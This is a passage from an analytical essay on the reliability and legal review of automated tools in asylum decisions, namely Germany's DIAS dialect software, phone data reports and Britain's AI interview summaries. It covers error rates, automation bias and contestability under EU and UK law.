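| Iraqi | 38 | 1 | 60 | 1 |

The software labels 240 of the 300 speakers correctly, a recognition rate of 80 percent. If every speaker claims to be a Syrian who speaks Levantine Arabic, the false-alarm rate is 12 percent, and the hit rate is 96 percent for Egyptians but only 62 percent for Iraqis. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8 if the likely impostors are Egyptian and about 5 if they are Iraqi. Neither ratio can be calculated from the recognition rate alone.

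For a real Syrian from the east who speaks like an Iraqi, the false-alarm rate is also 62 percent. The likelihood ratio between this person and an Iraqi impostor is 1, so the result shouldn't change the interviewer's opinion. The same is true of Hamid, because the label "Farsi" is just as likely for an Afghan who grew up in Mashhad as for an Iranian from Mashhad who pretends to be Afghan. Even software that recognised dialects perfectly could not tell the two apart. A report of "80 percent Farsi" therefore does not mean there is an 80 percent chance that Hamid is Iranian.

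A likelihood ratio needs two hypotheses, as Hoskin and colleagues insist in the dispute over language analysis. But the hypothesis that the applicant is truthful has to include the life the applicant describes.

Hoskin and colleagues reply, with good reason, that people can tailor a life story to explain a bad result. In one Dutch case, analysts found non-native features in the Kurmanji Kurdish of a woman who claimed to speak nothing else. A counter-expert then attributed these features to an Assyrian-speaking childhood that she had not mentioned in her original statements. An authority can largely avoid this problem by recording where applicants have lived, and with whom, before it tests them.

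### What the published contradiction rates reveal

The German government publishes how often DIAS reports fail to support applicants, a share that was 22 percent in 2022. This share, c, mixes hits and false alarms:

c = h × b + f × (1 − b)

The official statistics give one equation for three unknowns: the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the share of claims that were false. They therefore fit both of the following cases equally well. If the hit rate is 85 percent and the false-alarm rate is 15 percent, then 10 percent of the claims were false, and 61 percent of the contradicted applicants told the truth. If the hit rate is the same but the false-alarm rate is 5 percent, then 21 percent of the claims were false, and 18 percent of the contradicted applicants told the truth.

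The share of claims that the software contradicts, c, limits how high the false-alarm rate can be for some groups. As long as the software contradicts false claims at least as often as true ones, the false-alarm rate can't exceed c. For Moroccans in the first half of 2022, c was 3 percent according to the 2022 answer to the Bundestag, so an assumed false-alarm rate of 15 percent is far too high for them. For Yemenis, c was 72.2 percent. Even if half of the Yemeni claims had been false and the software had contradicted all of those, it would still have contradicted 44 percent of the truthful Yemenis. There were few Yemenis, but the gap between the two groups is much too wide to be due to chance.

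An average error rate therefore understates how strongly a contradiction counts as evidence against a Moroccan applicant and overstates it for a Yemeni. If the false-alarm rate for Yemenis was at least 44 percent, the likelihood ratio for them was at most 2.3.

### Who gets tested

The base rate in the formula is the share of false claims among the people tested, who are a selected group. BAMF tests people without papers, and its instruction *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren* also lets it ask for a speech sample when officials doubt someone's stated origin. Testing people because of doubts probably raises the base rate, which makes a result that contradicts the applicant's claim more credible. But the doubt and the result may both come from the way the person speaks. If an official asks for a recording because Hamid sounds Iranian, the label "Farsi" repeats what the official already heard.

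Missing papers are a much weaker reason to assume a high base rate of false claims about origin, since many people without papers qualify for protection. Those who do not qualify are not all lying about their origin either, because BAMF can believe that someone is Algerian and still find no risk of persecution.

The Home Office's *Language analysis testing of asylum applicants* (2011) shows how selection can distort the results of a test. Britain had human analysts test about 5 percent of applicants, mostly from nationalities among which it suspected many false claims. In a pilot from 2008 to 2010, the analysts judged that 850 people, or 31 percent of those tested, did not come from the country they claimed. Because of how people were selected, this figure can't be extended to other applicants, and nobody checked how many of the 850 had told the truth. The Foreign Office, which funded the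 pilot, had made it an indicator of success that 9 to 15 percent of applications fail after a test, so a method with more false alarms would have scored higher.

In an earlier pilot, the Home Office stopped testing Eritreans who spoke Tigre or Tigrinya because most of them proved to be Eritrean. After that, the analysts concluded that every Amharic speaker who claimed to be Eritrean was, or was likely to be, Ethiopian. They may have been right every time, but an Eritrean who grew up in Ethiopia would also speak Amharic, and a test that automatically rejected every Amharic speaker would have produced the same result.

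### When the same evidence counts twice

How much a second contradiction adds depends on whether the two tools make the same errors. Suppose Hamid's phone report also points to Iran, and each tool is right 85 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both tools will contradict about 21 of the 950 truthful applicants and 36 of the 50 untruthful ones, so 63 percent of the people with two contradictions will have made a false claim. If the tools always give the same result, the figure stays at 23 percent.

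For applicants like Hamid, the true figure is close to the lower one, because his accent and his contacts both come from his childhood in Mashhad. To weigh a second result correctly, an interviewer needs to know how much more often it occurs with false claims than with true ones *among people the first tool has already contradicted*. No authority has published these figures for any pair of tools.

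Interviewers use DIAS reports to choose their questions, so they can end up counting the same evidence twice. Using the reports this way is sensible, but more questions produce more contradictions, including from honest people. Suppose 20 percent of truthful applicants and 60 percent of untruthful ones contradict themselves under an ordinary set of questions, a likelihood ratio of 3. Adding a second set that is equally effective and independent of the first raises these shares to 36 and 84 percent, and the ratio for "at least one contradiction" falls to 2.3. If an interviewer gives Hamid's wrong date its usual weight and then adds the dialect report as separate evidence, the case against him will look stronger than it is.

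### Why the truth seldom comes out

Statisticians speak of "selective labels" when a decision determines whether anyone learns the true outcome. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives the example of a bank, which must grant a loan to learn whether the customer repays it. Similarly, a court must grant bail to learn whether a defendant would return for trial.

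Asylum authorities are worse off, because they usually don't learn the truth whether they grant or refuse a claim. Occasionally a passport turns up or a consulate confirms a nationality, but this happens more often for people from countries with working administrations. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that standard corrections for this kind of missing data assume that every kind of case has some realistic chance of being confirmed one way or the other. That assumption hardly holds for a stateless Kurd or someone from a village whose registry burned down. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that when decision-makers have seen information that the algorithm lacks, the data may only narrow the algorithm's performance to a range.

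The authority's own decisions can't reliably show how often DIAS is wrong, because those decisions may depend on DIAS's results. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) warns that past decisions influence the outcomes developers use to judge a tool. If officials rejected the claimed origin whenever DIAS contradicted it and accepted it otherwise, DIAS's results would match every decision, however often they were wrong.

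Appeals look like a better check. The Bundesregierung's *Ergänzende Informationen zur Asylstatistik für das erste Halbjahr 2025* (2025) begins with figures that the members of parliament who asked the questions had compiled from earlier government answers. In 2024, 15,424 people obtained protection after BAMF had first refused them, 6,913 of them through the courts. The courts ruled for 18 percent of the applicants whose cases they decided on the merits, and for 53 percent of the Afghans in that group.

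Courts have corrected many refusals, but we can learn little about the tools from these numbers. A court may grant protection because conditions in the country have worsened or because it assesses the risk differently, even when nobody disputes the applicant's origin. More than half of the lawsuits end without a decision on the merits, and the government itself says that these outcomes do not confirm BAMF's refusal. Some people with good cases never sue, partly because the deadlines are very short. Wrongful grants hardly ever reach a court, since the recipients have no reason to challenge them.

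The British comparison was just as inconclusive. Among applicants who had undergone language analysis, 54 percent appealed, compared with 46 percent of the others. The Home Office found no statistically significant difference in how often the two groups' appeals succeeded. The tested cases may have been harder from the start, and tribunals gave the analyses little weight at the time.

Disagreement between experts gives a rough lower limit on their combined error rate. Hoskin and colleagues cite an estimate that government analysts and counter-experts disagree in 40 to 70 percent of the cases they both examine. If both sides give a definite answer and disagree in 40 percent of cases, their error rates must add up to at least 40 percent. The estimate doesn't show which side makes more errors, and it covers only cases that someone chose to contest.

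### Which mistake is worse

A probability doesn't settle what to do. Let p be the probability that a claim is false, R the harm of a wrongful refusal and G the harm of a wrongful grant. Refusing does less expected harm than granting only if

p × G > (1 − p) × R

In the first example, p is 23 percent after a contradiction. A refusal on that basis would make sense only if a wrongful grant were more than three times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If 20 percent of claims are false, p is 59 percent. Refusal would then be the better choice if the two mistakes were equally bad, but not if a wrongful refusal were one and a half times as bad as a wrongful grant.

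A wrongful refusal can do irreversible harm, but wrongful grants also do harm. They use up housing and public money, reward people who pay for a false story, and can weaken public support for asylum, which would eventually hurt refugees too. In rare cases the person is dangerous. But a state that discovers the deception can usually withdraw the status, and some people who lie about their origin have a genuine fear of persecution elsewhere. A typical wrongful grant therefore seems unlikely to be as bad as a typical wrongful refusal, let alone three times as bad.

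If the authority only wants to ask another question, the harm to a truthful applicant is usually small, so a much lower probability is enough to justify asking it.

### When a weak signal helps

The best defence of the tools is that they can help an authority with limited time choose which interviews to prepare more carefully. In the first example, the tool contradicts 185 people, including 43 of the 50 who made false claims, so the authority could find most of the false claims by preparing those interviews more carefully. Defenders can also argue that human judgment, the alternative, may be worse.

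Minkin and Brandner's condition that border tools be more accurate than human experts seems too strict. Suppose 20 percent of claims are false, an interviewer is right 75 percent of the time and a tool is right 70 percent of the time. If the interviewer suspects a claim, the probability that it is false is 43 percent. If the tool also flags it, and their errors are independent, the probability rises to 64 percent. The tool helps even though it is less accurate, because it makes different mistakes. A more accurate tool could add little if it misjudges the same applicants as interviewers do.

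The defence therefore requires evidence on the tool's hit and false-alarm rates for the relevant group, interviewers' error rates on the same cases, the overlap between the two sets of errors, and whether interviewers give the result its proper weight. Authorities have published none of this for DIAS or for phone reports.

### What a sound validation study would need

The authority would first have to define what it is testing. For DIAS, it would have to decide in advance which labels count as contradicting, for example, a claim to come from Yemen, and measure errors about nationality separately from errors about where a person learned to speak.

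The study would need people whose origin is known from evidence other than the tool or the asylum decision. BAMF could include applicants who produce a passport later and invite those who already have one to make a recording purely for the study. Those invited may be more urban or better educated than people without papers, so the researchers should record both characteristics and compare people who are similar in both. To measure the hit rate, they could recruit documented Iranians and Egyptians and pay them extra if they pass as Afghans or Syrians.

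None of the test speakers should appear in the training data, and the recordings should come from real offices, phones and interpreters. After the large drop in accuracy at NADI 2026, Sullivan and colleagues suggested that future tests measure performance in several domains. For BAMF, the domains could be different offices and recording tasks.

Researchers need a large enough sample of each group, including people from border regions and people who grew up abroad. To estimate a false-alarm rate of 15 percent to within 5 percentage points, they need about 200 truthful speakers per group. Even if the software makes no mistakes with 60 speakers, the true rate could still be 5 percent. Samples of this size are manageable for an authority that ran almost 30,000 analyses in 2022.

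Finally, the researchers would have to test interviewers' decisions as well as the software. They could give interviewers files on people of known origin, include the tool's report in a randomly chosen half, and count how many true and false claims the interviewers accept with and without it. Language analysts could judge the same recordings. If the researchers used volunteers and mock files, the test would not affect anyone's real asylum claim.

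## The difference between assisting a decision and making it

When critics ask about error rates, authorities usually answer that their tools only assist and that people decide. According to Manzotti, the German government says a DIAS result can neither confirm nor refute an applicant's stated origin and only provides an indication for the interview. EIN's *Home Office expand AI use asylum decision making after promising pilot results* quotes the British Home Office's promise that AI would speed up asylum casework "without compromising on the quality of human decisions".

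The Home Office had used a similar defence before. Between 2015 and 2020 it ran software that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and the level affected how closely officials examined an application. Two organisations challenged this as discriminatory, and the Home Office replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, reports that the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool before a court could hear the case, so no judge ruled on the argument.

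The argument deserves a test, because if officials reliably catch a tool's mistakes, even a high false-alarm rate does applicants little harm.

### Automated decisions and decision aids

An automated decision takes effect without any person exercising meaningful judgement on the case. Norway's immigration directorate, for example, lets software approve some applications for family immigration and citizenship, and a caseworker handles all the others. All the fully automated decisions that Palmiotto found in migration and asylum were favourable.

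A decision aid gives information to an official, who then reaches their own conclusion. DIAS, phone reports and interview summaries are meant to be decision aids. But if the official who signs the decision routinely follows a tool's result without considering how reliable it is or whether other evidence outweighs it, the result determines the decision in practice.

Whether an automated assessment assists a decision or makes it depends on whether the official weighed the evidence. An assessment can tip a close case without making the decision. If Hamid's file were finely balanced, a genuine birth certificate could tip it too, and nobody would say that the certificate had made the decision.

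### Four premises about human review

For human review to protect applicants from a tool's mistakes, four things must be true:

1. The official sees other evidence.
2. The official knows the tool's limits.
3. The official is free to depart from the result.
4. The official does depart from it when it is wrong, and mostly only then.

The first premise is formally true at BAMF, whose officials always have the interview and information about the country. But they may have little else when an applicant has no papers, and the interview isn't fully independent of the dialect report because the interviewer reads the report first.

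The second premise is the weakest. Based on BAMF's replies to a freedom of information request, Beck reports that staff have no proper training in how DIAS works or in its limits, and no specific training on the tendency to rely on a machine too much or selectively. Better training would be of limited help without false-alarm rates for particular groups, such as Yemenis. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the EU's AI Act provides for something like a general warning about overreliance, which would not supply those rates.

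The third premise is formally true, since no known rule obliges officials in Germany or Britain to follow a result. Whether they feel free to ignore it depends on their working conditions. According to Palmiotto, data protection authorities and courts that assess human involvement therefore look at training, reporting lines and chains of approval. Studies cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that complex tasks and time pressure may make people rely more on decision aids, and asylum officials face a great deal of both.

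Letting officials override a tool does not necessarily benefit the person being assessed. Frankel (2026) reports that immigration officials in the United States have overridden a tool's recommendations against detention, or altered the algorithm so that it recommended detention more often. These officials were not deferring to the tool, but their review protected nobody from detention in those cases.

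### Experiments with public officials

The fourth premise needs to be tested by experiment, but there seems to be no published experiment on asylum or immigration officials. The nearest evidence comes from other public services.

Researchers distinguish two problems. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits what a person already believes, such as a stereotype about an ethnic group.

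Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers using a prediction of their performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, others that a human expert had. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The second, with 904, found the same, but it also found selective adherence. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence.

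These null results support the authorities' argument, and the third is especially relevant because it involved real officials. One possible explanation is that Dutch civil servants had become unusually wary after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which an algorithm had helped to drive thousands of families into debt. The scandal led the Dutch government to resign in 2021. German officials have had no comparable warning about DIAS.

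The experiments also show only that people trusted an algorithm no more than they trusted a human expert. In Hamid's case, an official who gave a DIAS report as much weight as a linguist's analysis would still be giving it far too much.

In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested 124 Dutch police officers, who completed 294 scenarios. In each scenario, an officer read about a burglary, an ATM robbery or a stabbing, saw a mock AI system recommend one of two places to intercept the suspects, and then chose between them. On a seven-point scale, the officers' trust in unexplained recommendations averaged 5.26 when these matched the usual professional view and 4.73 when they did not. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it, although that result was only just statistically significant.

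Selten and colleagues conclude that officers don't follow AI blindly and can correct some of its mistakes, but are unlikely to correct mistakes that match their own. The first half of this conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The scenarios had no known right answer, so the experiment shows whether officers trusted the AI or their own judgment, but not whether that trust was justified.

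Studies of officials at work also find that they rarely follow automated tools blindly. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of American caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores, noticed very high or low ones, and seldom changed a decision to fit the score. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and did not account for the family's circumstances. Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed frontline officials and found that most combined a tool with their own judgement and few deferred to it.

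A child welfare worker often knows things about a family that are missing from the software's data. But an asylum interviewer who speaks no Persian cannot tell by listening whether a DIAS result of "80 percent Farsi" is plausible. Officials may therefore defer to a dialect report more than these studies suggest, though nobody has tested this.

Outside public administration, the results vary. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9 percent of trials, and West Point cadets in 3.9 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. By contrast, people in a simulated hiring task mirrored the biases in the AI's recommendations, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases study finds* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes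 that the strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and people's accountability.

### Why the number of overrides proves little

If an authority counts how often its officials depart from an automated result, the count may show that they think for themselves, but not that they decide well. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews studies in which people typically departed from algorithmic advice in the wrong cases. American judges, for instance, often deviate from risk assessments, and usually for the worse.

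The earlier example of 1,000 applicants, in which the tool contradicted 143 truthful people and 43 untruthful ones, shows why this matters. The following override rates are assumptions:

| How officials review contradictions | Truthful people still contradicted | Untruthful people still contradicted | Truthful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| They accept all of them | 143 | 43 | 77% |
| They override 60% at random | 57 | 17 | 77% |
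| They override 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the correct ones | 29 | 34 | 46% |

The officials in the last two rows both override most of the wrong contradictions. Those in the second row do so only because they trust the tool less overall, so a contradiction they accept is no more reliable than it was before they reviewed it. To find out which row describes its officials, an authority would have to test them on cases with a known answer.

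### When the result comes before the interview

Manzotti objects that producing the dialect report before the interview gives the software priority over the applicant's testimony, and thinks the report very likely prejudices the interviewer.

The report can change the questions in an interview, and harder questions produce more contradictions even from honest people. It may also change how the interviewer understands the answers. If Hamid can't name a shop in Herat, an interviewer with no report may ask where he grew up. One who has just read "80 percent Farsi" may see the gap as confirmation that he is Iranian. In the police experiment, people trusted advice that agreed with what they already thought. Advice that comes first may help shape what the interviewer thinks, so that everything afterwards seems to agree with it. This is a plausible extension of the findings, but none of these experiments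 varied when people saw the advice.

BAMF has a reasonable argument for its sequence. An official must put a contradiction to the applicant before relying on it, so an interviewer who first saw the report after the interview would have to invite Hamid back. But to avoid this, the interviewer only needs to have the report before the interview ends.

The early timing also makes it hard to trace a report's influence. BAMF can't say precisely how its officials weigh DIAS reports in their decisions, according to Beck, and Manzotti found no clear guidance on the question. Suppose a written refusal never mentions DIAS and rests entirely on Hamid's contradictory answers about Herat. Neither Hamid nor a judge could tell from the decision whether the official ignored the report or asked the questions that produced those answers because of it.

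### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or similarly significantly affects them. European regulators read "solely" to mean without meaningful human intervention. Merely accepting the system's output doesn't count as meaningful intervention. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data.

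The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted the article in December 2023, in *Case C‑634/21*. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It told her the score and described the method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions, the same defence asylum authorities use.

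The Court named three conditions. There must be a decision, based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability about a person. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, and the German court had found that a bank almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. Since the score played a "determining role", producing it was itself an automated decision. The Court reasoned that a narrower interpretation would leave a gap in protection, because the agency could call its score merely preparatory and the bank generally could not explain how the score was produced.

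Such decisions are prohibited in principle, even if the person concerned does not object. The exceptions are those necessary for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or authorised by a law with suitable safeguards. The safeguards must include sound statistical procedures, measures to minimise errors and prevent discrimination, and the right to obtain human intervention, be heard and challenge the decision.

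According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the city's data protection commissioner saw consequences of the SCHUFA judgment beyond credit scoring, because authorities and companies often use AI to prepare decisions. Palmiotto welcomes the judgment but thinks it will be harder to apply elsewhere. SCHUFA was an easy case because there was evidence that banks exercised hardly any discretion.

### Applying the test to a dialect report

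No court has ruled on whether Article 22 covers a dialect report, so any answer is an argument from the SCHUFA judgment. Such a report probably meets the first two conditions, because "80 percent Farsi" is a probability about a person and software calculates it without human judgement.

The third condition is the hardest to assess. The German court knew what happened to loan applicants with low scores. BAMF records whether a DIAS report supported the applicant, but has not published how often it then refused the claim. Even that figure could mislead, because BAMF rejects most Algerians whatever the DIAS result. A high refusal rate among Algerians whose reports contradicted their claims would therefore not show that the reports determined the refusals. A better test would compare decisions on similar files with and without a report.

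The gap that worried the Court is also smaller here, because BAMF both produces the report and decides the claim. BAMF can't tell Hamid to ask someone else for an explanation, though it may still refuse to give one.

On present evidence, a routine DIAS report probably falls outside Article 22. The case for applying Article 22 is much stronger if the file contains nothing else about origin and an official refuses the claim because of the report and the answers it prompted. It would be stronger still if authorities used a European dialect tool during screening at the border, as Manzotti expects. The tool's result could send applicants into a procedure with fewer safeguards before anyone had heard their full account. Applicants can have an error noted on the screening form, but the few days available leave little time to investigate it.

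If Article 22 did apply, BAMF would need a law with suitable safeguards. The German Asylum Act allows officials to use recorded speech to determine origin if they inform the applicant beforehand, but notice alone would hardly be enough. The regulation's preamble also says that automated decisions of this kind should not concern children, and BAMF uses DIAS on applicants from the age of 14.

### Applying it to an interview summary

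The test fits a summary like the Home Office's less well, because the summary contains neither a score nor a recommendation. A court would have to interpret the word "decision" very broadly to cover a paraphrase of what the applicant said, and no court appears to have done so. The judgment doesn't bind British courts, since Britain has left the EU, but an EU authority could introduce a program similar to the Home Office's.

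The counterargument is that a summary can decide a claim if the official reads nothing else. If an official refused Hamid because of the altered sentence about the armed men, the program's wording would have determined the outcome. Open Rights Group similarly argues that a human signature on the decision does not correct a flawed summary. But the obvious legal objection in that case is that the official failed to examine the evidence, which asylum law requires with or without software.

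Hamid could also rely on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, which applies even when a human makes the decision. A summary that reports his guess as a fact is an inaccurate record of what he said. He would only have to prove that the summary was wrong, not that it played a determining role in the decision.

### How to design the review

Authorities could show the interviewer the result only after a first judgement. The interviewer would ask about Hamid's life, note a provisional view of his origin, and only then open the report and discuss any contradiction with him. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes reducing overreliance through designs that prompt people to think before accepting advice, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists deliberate thinking among the possible remedies. The disadvantage, which follows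 from the police experiment, is that officials who have already formed an opinion may dismiss a correct report that contradicts it. That risk seems acceptable for a tool with unknown error rates.

**Written reasons** have better support. According to research cited in *Computer Says No* (2021), people who expect to be held accountable examine decisions more thoroughly, which reduces automation bias. But *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found that workers doing an image task relied on AI about 14 percent less when others could see how much they relied on it. They also took slightly longer, but did not get better at recognising the AI's mistakes. The effect was comparable to overriding some of its recommendations at random, as in the second row of the table above.

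Asylum authorities already have to give written reasons for a refusal, so a useful rule would specify what those reasons must include. Officials would have to state the tool's result, the applicant's explanation of it, and why they rejected that explanation. Explanations supplied by the software are a weaker remedy, and in the police experiment they had no significant effect on trust.

A second reviewer helps only if their errors differ from those of the first. Suppose a contradiction counts against an applicant only if two officials accept it, and both are as discerning as those in the last row of the table. If they judge independently, the number of truthful people still contradicted falls from 29 to about 6, while the number of untruthful people still contradicted falls only from 34 to 27. If the second official reads the first one's reasoning and agrees, these numbers don't change. The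 second reviewer should therefore see the evidence before the first one's conclusion. This argument rests on arithmetic, so an authority would still have to measure how independent its reviewers are.

A ban on relying on the result alone is the easiest rule to adopt and to evade. The German government's position that DIAS neither confirms nor refutes an origin is already close to such a ban. An official can satisfy it by also citing one small contradiction from the interview, even if the report prompted the question that revealed it. A stricter version would require the official to explain why the refusal would stand without the report or the answers to questions it prompted. Officials could do that honestly only if they had recorded their view of the applicant's origin before opening the report.

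## What an applicant needs in order to contest a result

When officials miss a tool's mistake, the applicant may be the only person left who could notice it. Contestability is a person's practical ability to learn of a result that an authority uses against them, understand it, rebut it and have it corrected.

Transparency means only that information about a tool is available to anyone who looks for it. The German government told parliament in 2022 where BAMF had obtained the recordings that trained DIAS. Yet Vallorani, writing for a refugee law blog in November 2026, believed that most of the sources were still undisclosed. If a writer on the subject can miss this disclosure, Hamid is unlikely to find it before his interview.

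An explanation of how the software reached a result could show Hamid why it labelled his speech "Farsi", but it doesn't oblige anyone to listen to his objection. An appeal does, because a court can overturn a refusal. But Hamid can appeal without learning that the authority used the software, and the court may then never examine the result.

### Five conditions

To contest a result, an applicant needs all of the following:

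1. They know that the authority used a tool.
2. They can see what it produced.
3. They understand what the result is based on and how often the tool is wrong about people like them.
4. They have enough time, and a lawyer or an expert if they need one.
5. Someone with the power to set the result aside considers their objection.

Small gaps at each step can together block most objections. Suppose 80 percent of the applicants whom a tool wrongly contradicts know about it, 80 percent of those see the result, and so on through all five steps. Only about a third (0.8⁵) would get a proper objection to someone who could act on it.

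How much an applicant has to understand about the software depends on the mistake. Hamid can accept the label "Farsi" and explain that he grew up in Mashhad, without knowing how the software works or anything else about it. A Yemeni who is labelled "Egyptian" but has never been to Egypt has no such explanation. The best argument would be that DIAS contradicted a suspiciously high share of Yemenis in early 2022, but the applicant or a lawyer would have to know that.

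### Three results compared

| Condition | Dialect report (Germany) | Phone report (Germany) | AI interview summary (Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing about the tool | Yes, but with little information | Yes, the applicant hands over the phone | No |
| Seeing the result | In the case file; the interviewer must raise a contradiction | In the case file, if a BAMF lawyer releases it | No, although the applicant can correct the transcript |
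| Understanding its basis and error rate | Overall recognition rates only | No error rates, but the applicant can compare the report with the phone | Some test results; the model's instructions are secret |
| Time and help | At the interview and on appeal; a counter-expert needs the recording | At the interview and on appeal; the phone itself can supply evidence | Only after the decision, by comparing it with the transcript |
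| A reviewer who can set it aside | The official, then a court | The official, then a court | A tribunal, which may not know that a summary exists |

The phone report is the easiest of the three to rebut because the applicant still has the original data. If a pie chart shows mostly Iranian contacts, Hamid can open his address book and point out his relatives in Herat. He has no copy of the two minutes of speech he recorded on BAMF's phone. On Verfassungsblog, Beck calls the information that applicants receive about DIAS scarce and rudimentary. They can object to the report at the hearing and offer further evidence, but they cannot find out how much it influenced the decision.

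The British summary fails the first two conditions. Illingworth points out the odd result that an applicant may correct the interview record but may not see its summary. A correct transcript helps Hamid only if someone consults it. If the refusal letter says he changed his story about the armed men, his lawyer can take a few minutes to find the qualifier in the transcript that the summary omitted. If the summary left out his online posts and the letter says only that the Taliban would have no reason to be interested in him, the lawyer can still cite the transcript, but can't tell whether the software or the official overlooked the passage.

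An error is easier to contest if it is visible in the decision. The Home Office refused a Moroccan woman who said she had fled child marriage, rape and years of abuse, and it cited a country note of July 2021 as proof that Morocco could protect her. According to The Law Platform's *UK Judge Questions Home Office's Alleged AI Use After Fake Evidence Cited*, the Upper Tribunal judge found that nobody could locate the note. The use of AI is only alleged. The judge could check the claim because the refusal letter named its source. However, refusal letters do not have to name any summary used in the decision.

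### The chance to explain at the interview

BAMF's main reply is that its interviewers must tell the applicant about a contradiction, and the applicant can then respond. This does protect applicants, and it may be enough for Hamid. He can explain the report in one sentence about his childhood, and an interviewer who understands the difference between nationality and upbringing will accept his explanation.

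It is much less useful when the software has made a mistake. The Yemeni in the earlier example can only say "I don't speak like an Egyptian" to someone who probably can't judge whether that's true, and there is no linguist present and no time to find one.

The duty covers only open contradictions, so an interviewer need not tell Hamid that the report prompted the questions about Herat. BAMF could largely fix this by giving applicants the report a week or so before the interview, along with the error rates for their group. Some dishonest applicants would use the week to prepare a story, but this would be harder if BAMF had already recorded where they say they have lived.

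Hamid cannot respond to the summary during his interview, because the program writes it afterward. By the time an official notices the apparent contradiction, he has gone home.

### The legal opinion of March 2026

The Home Office decided early on not to tell applicants about its summaries. In answer to a freedom of information request, it said this was because the tool is an additional aid and officials must still review the full transcript. Norris, then the responsible minister, told parliament in April 2026 that "no process and/or tooling details" go to asylum claimants and that AI had not changed this. In October a spokesperson said that officials could not use the tools in isolation and that the department would publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

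This position has some merit, since authorities don't normally send applicants an official's private notes, and a summary might seem similar. But unlike an official who opens a finished summary, officials who write their own notes have read the transcript and know roughly what they left out.

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a joint legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned, argues that applicants are entitled to know that the Home Office uses AI on their claims and how, and to receive what the AI produces. It relies on the common law of procedural fairness, which requires more of an authority the more a person has to lose. The lawyers apply this to asylum because a wrongful refusal can lead to persecution. They think the entitlement is strongest for the interview summary, because the applicant is best placed to correct it. They consider the current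 failure to tell applicants "likely to be unlawful".

A second argument relies on British data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to see and correct them. The law exempts cases where these rights would be likely to prejudice immigration control, but the lawyers can't foresee how the exemption could apply to a summary. That seems right, since Hamid would only be reading a summary of his own words.

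The opinion also cites Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. Before a state sends someone back, it must assess independently and rigorously whether they face a real risk of such treatment. The lawyers think using AI is compatible with this duty if the official considers all the original material, but they doubt that the Home Office has adequate safeguards to ensure this. They recommend an audit trail to show that officials have not skipped the source material.

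No court has tested these arguments. A campaign organisation paid for the opinion, which was based only on public information from before the summary tool's full rollout. The fairness argument is more ambitious, because a court would have to accept that an applicant is entitled to see a working aid. The data protection argument is more practical, because a lawyer can request all the personal data that the Home Office holds on a client, even without knowing whether a summary exists.

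Sending applicants the summary before the decision could use up much of the time the tool is supposed to save, since many would need an interpreter to check it. But it would catch errors while they are still easy to correct and, as the opinion notes, it would let outsiders see how accurate the tool is.

### Effective remedies and expert evidence in EU law

Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an effective remedy before a court. Collado Lopez explains that under European case law, the court must be able to assess whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent. The applicant must also have had a chance to be heard, and the authority must give adequate reasons. In *Ligue des droits humains*, a judgment on airline passenger data, the EU's Court of Justice observed that opaque automated processing can prevent people from understanding how the criteria work and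 from deciding whether to sue. Collado Lopez concludes that a formal right to appeal is not enough if the applicant knows nothing about how the system works.

In *F v Bevándorlási és Állampolgársági Hivatal* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how far an authority may rely on expert evidence. F, a Nigerian, had applied for asylum in Hungary because he feared persecution as a gay man. The authority found no fundamental contradictions in his statements, but rejected his application because a psychologist could not confirm his sexual orientation. The psychologist had used personality tests that included inkblots and drawing a person in the rain.

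The Court allowed expert reports, provided they respect fundamental rights, but neither the authority nor a court may base its decision solely on such a report or treat it as binding. The Court derived these limits from the rule that the authority itself must assess each claim individually, including the applicant's statements and personal circumstances. It added that a report like the one on F is suitable only if its methods are sufficiently reliable by the standards of the international scientific community.

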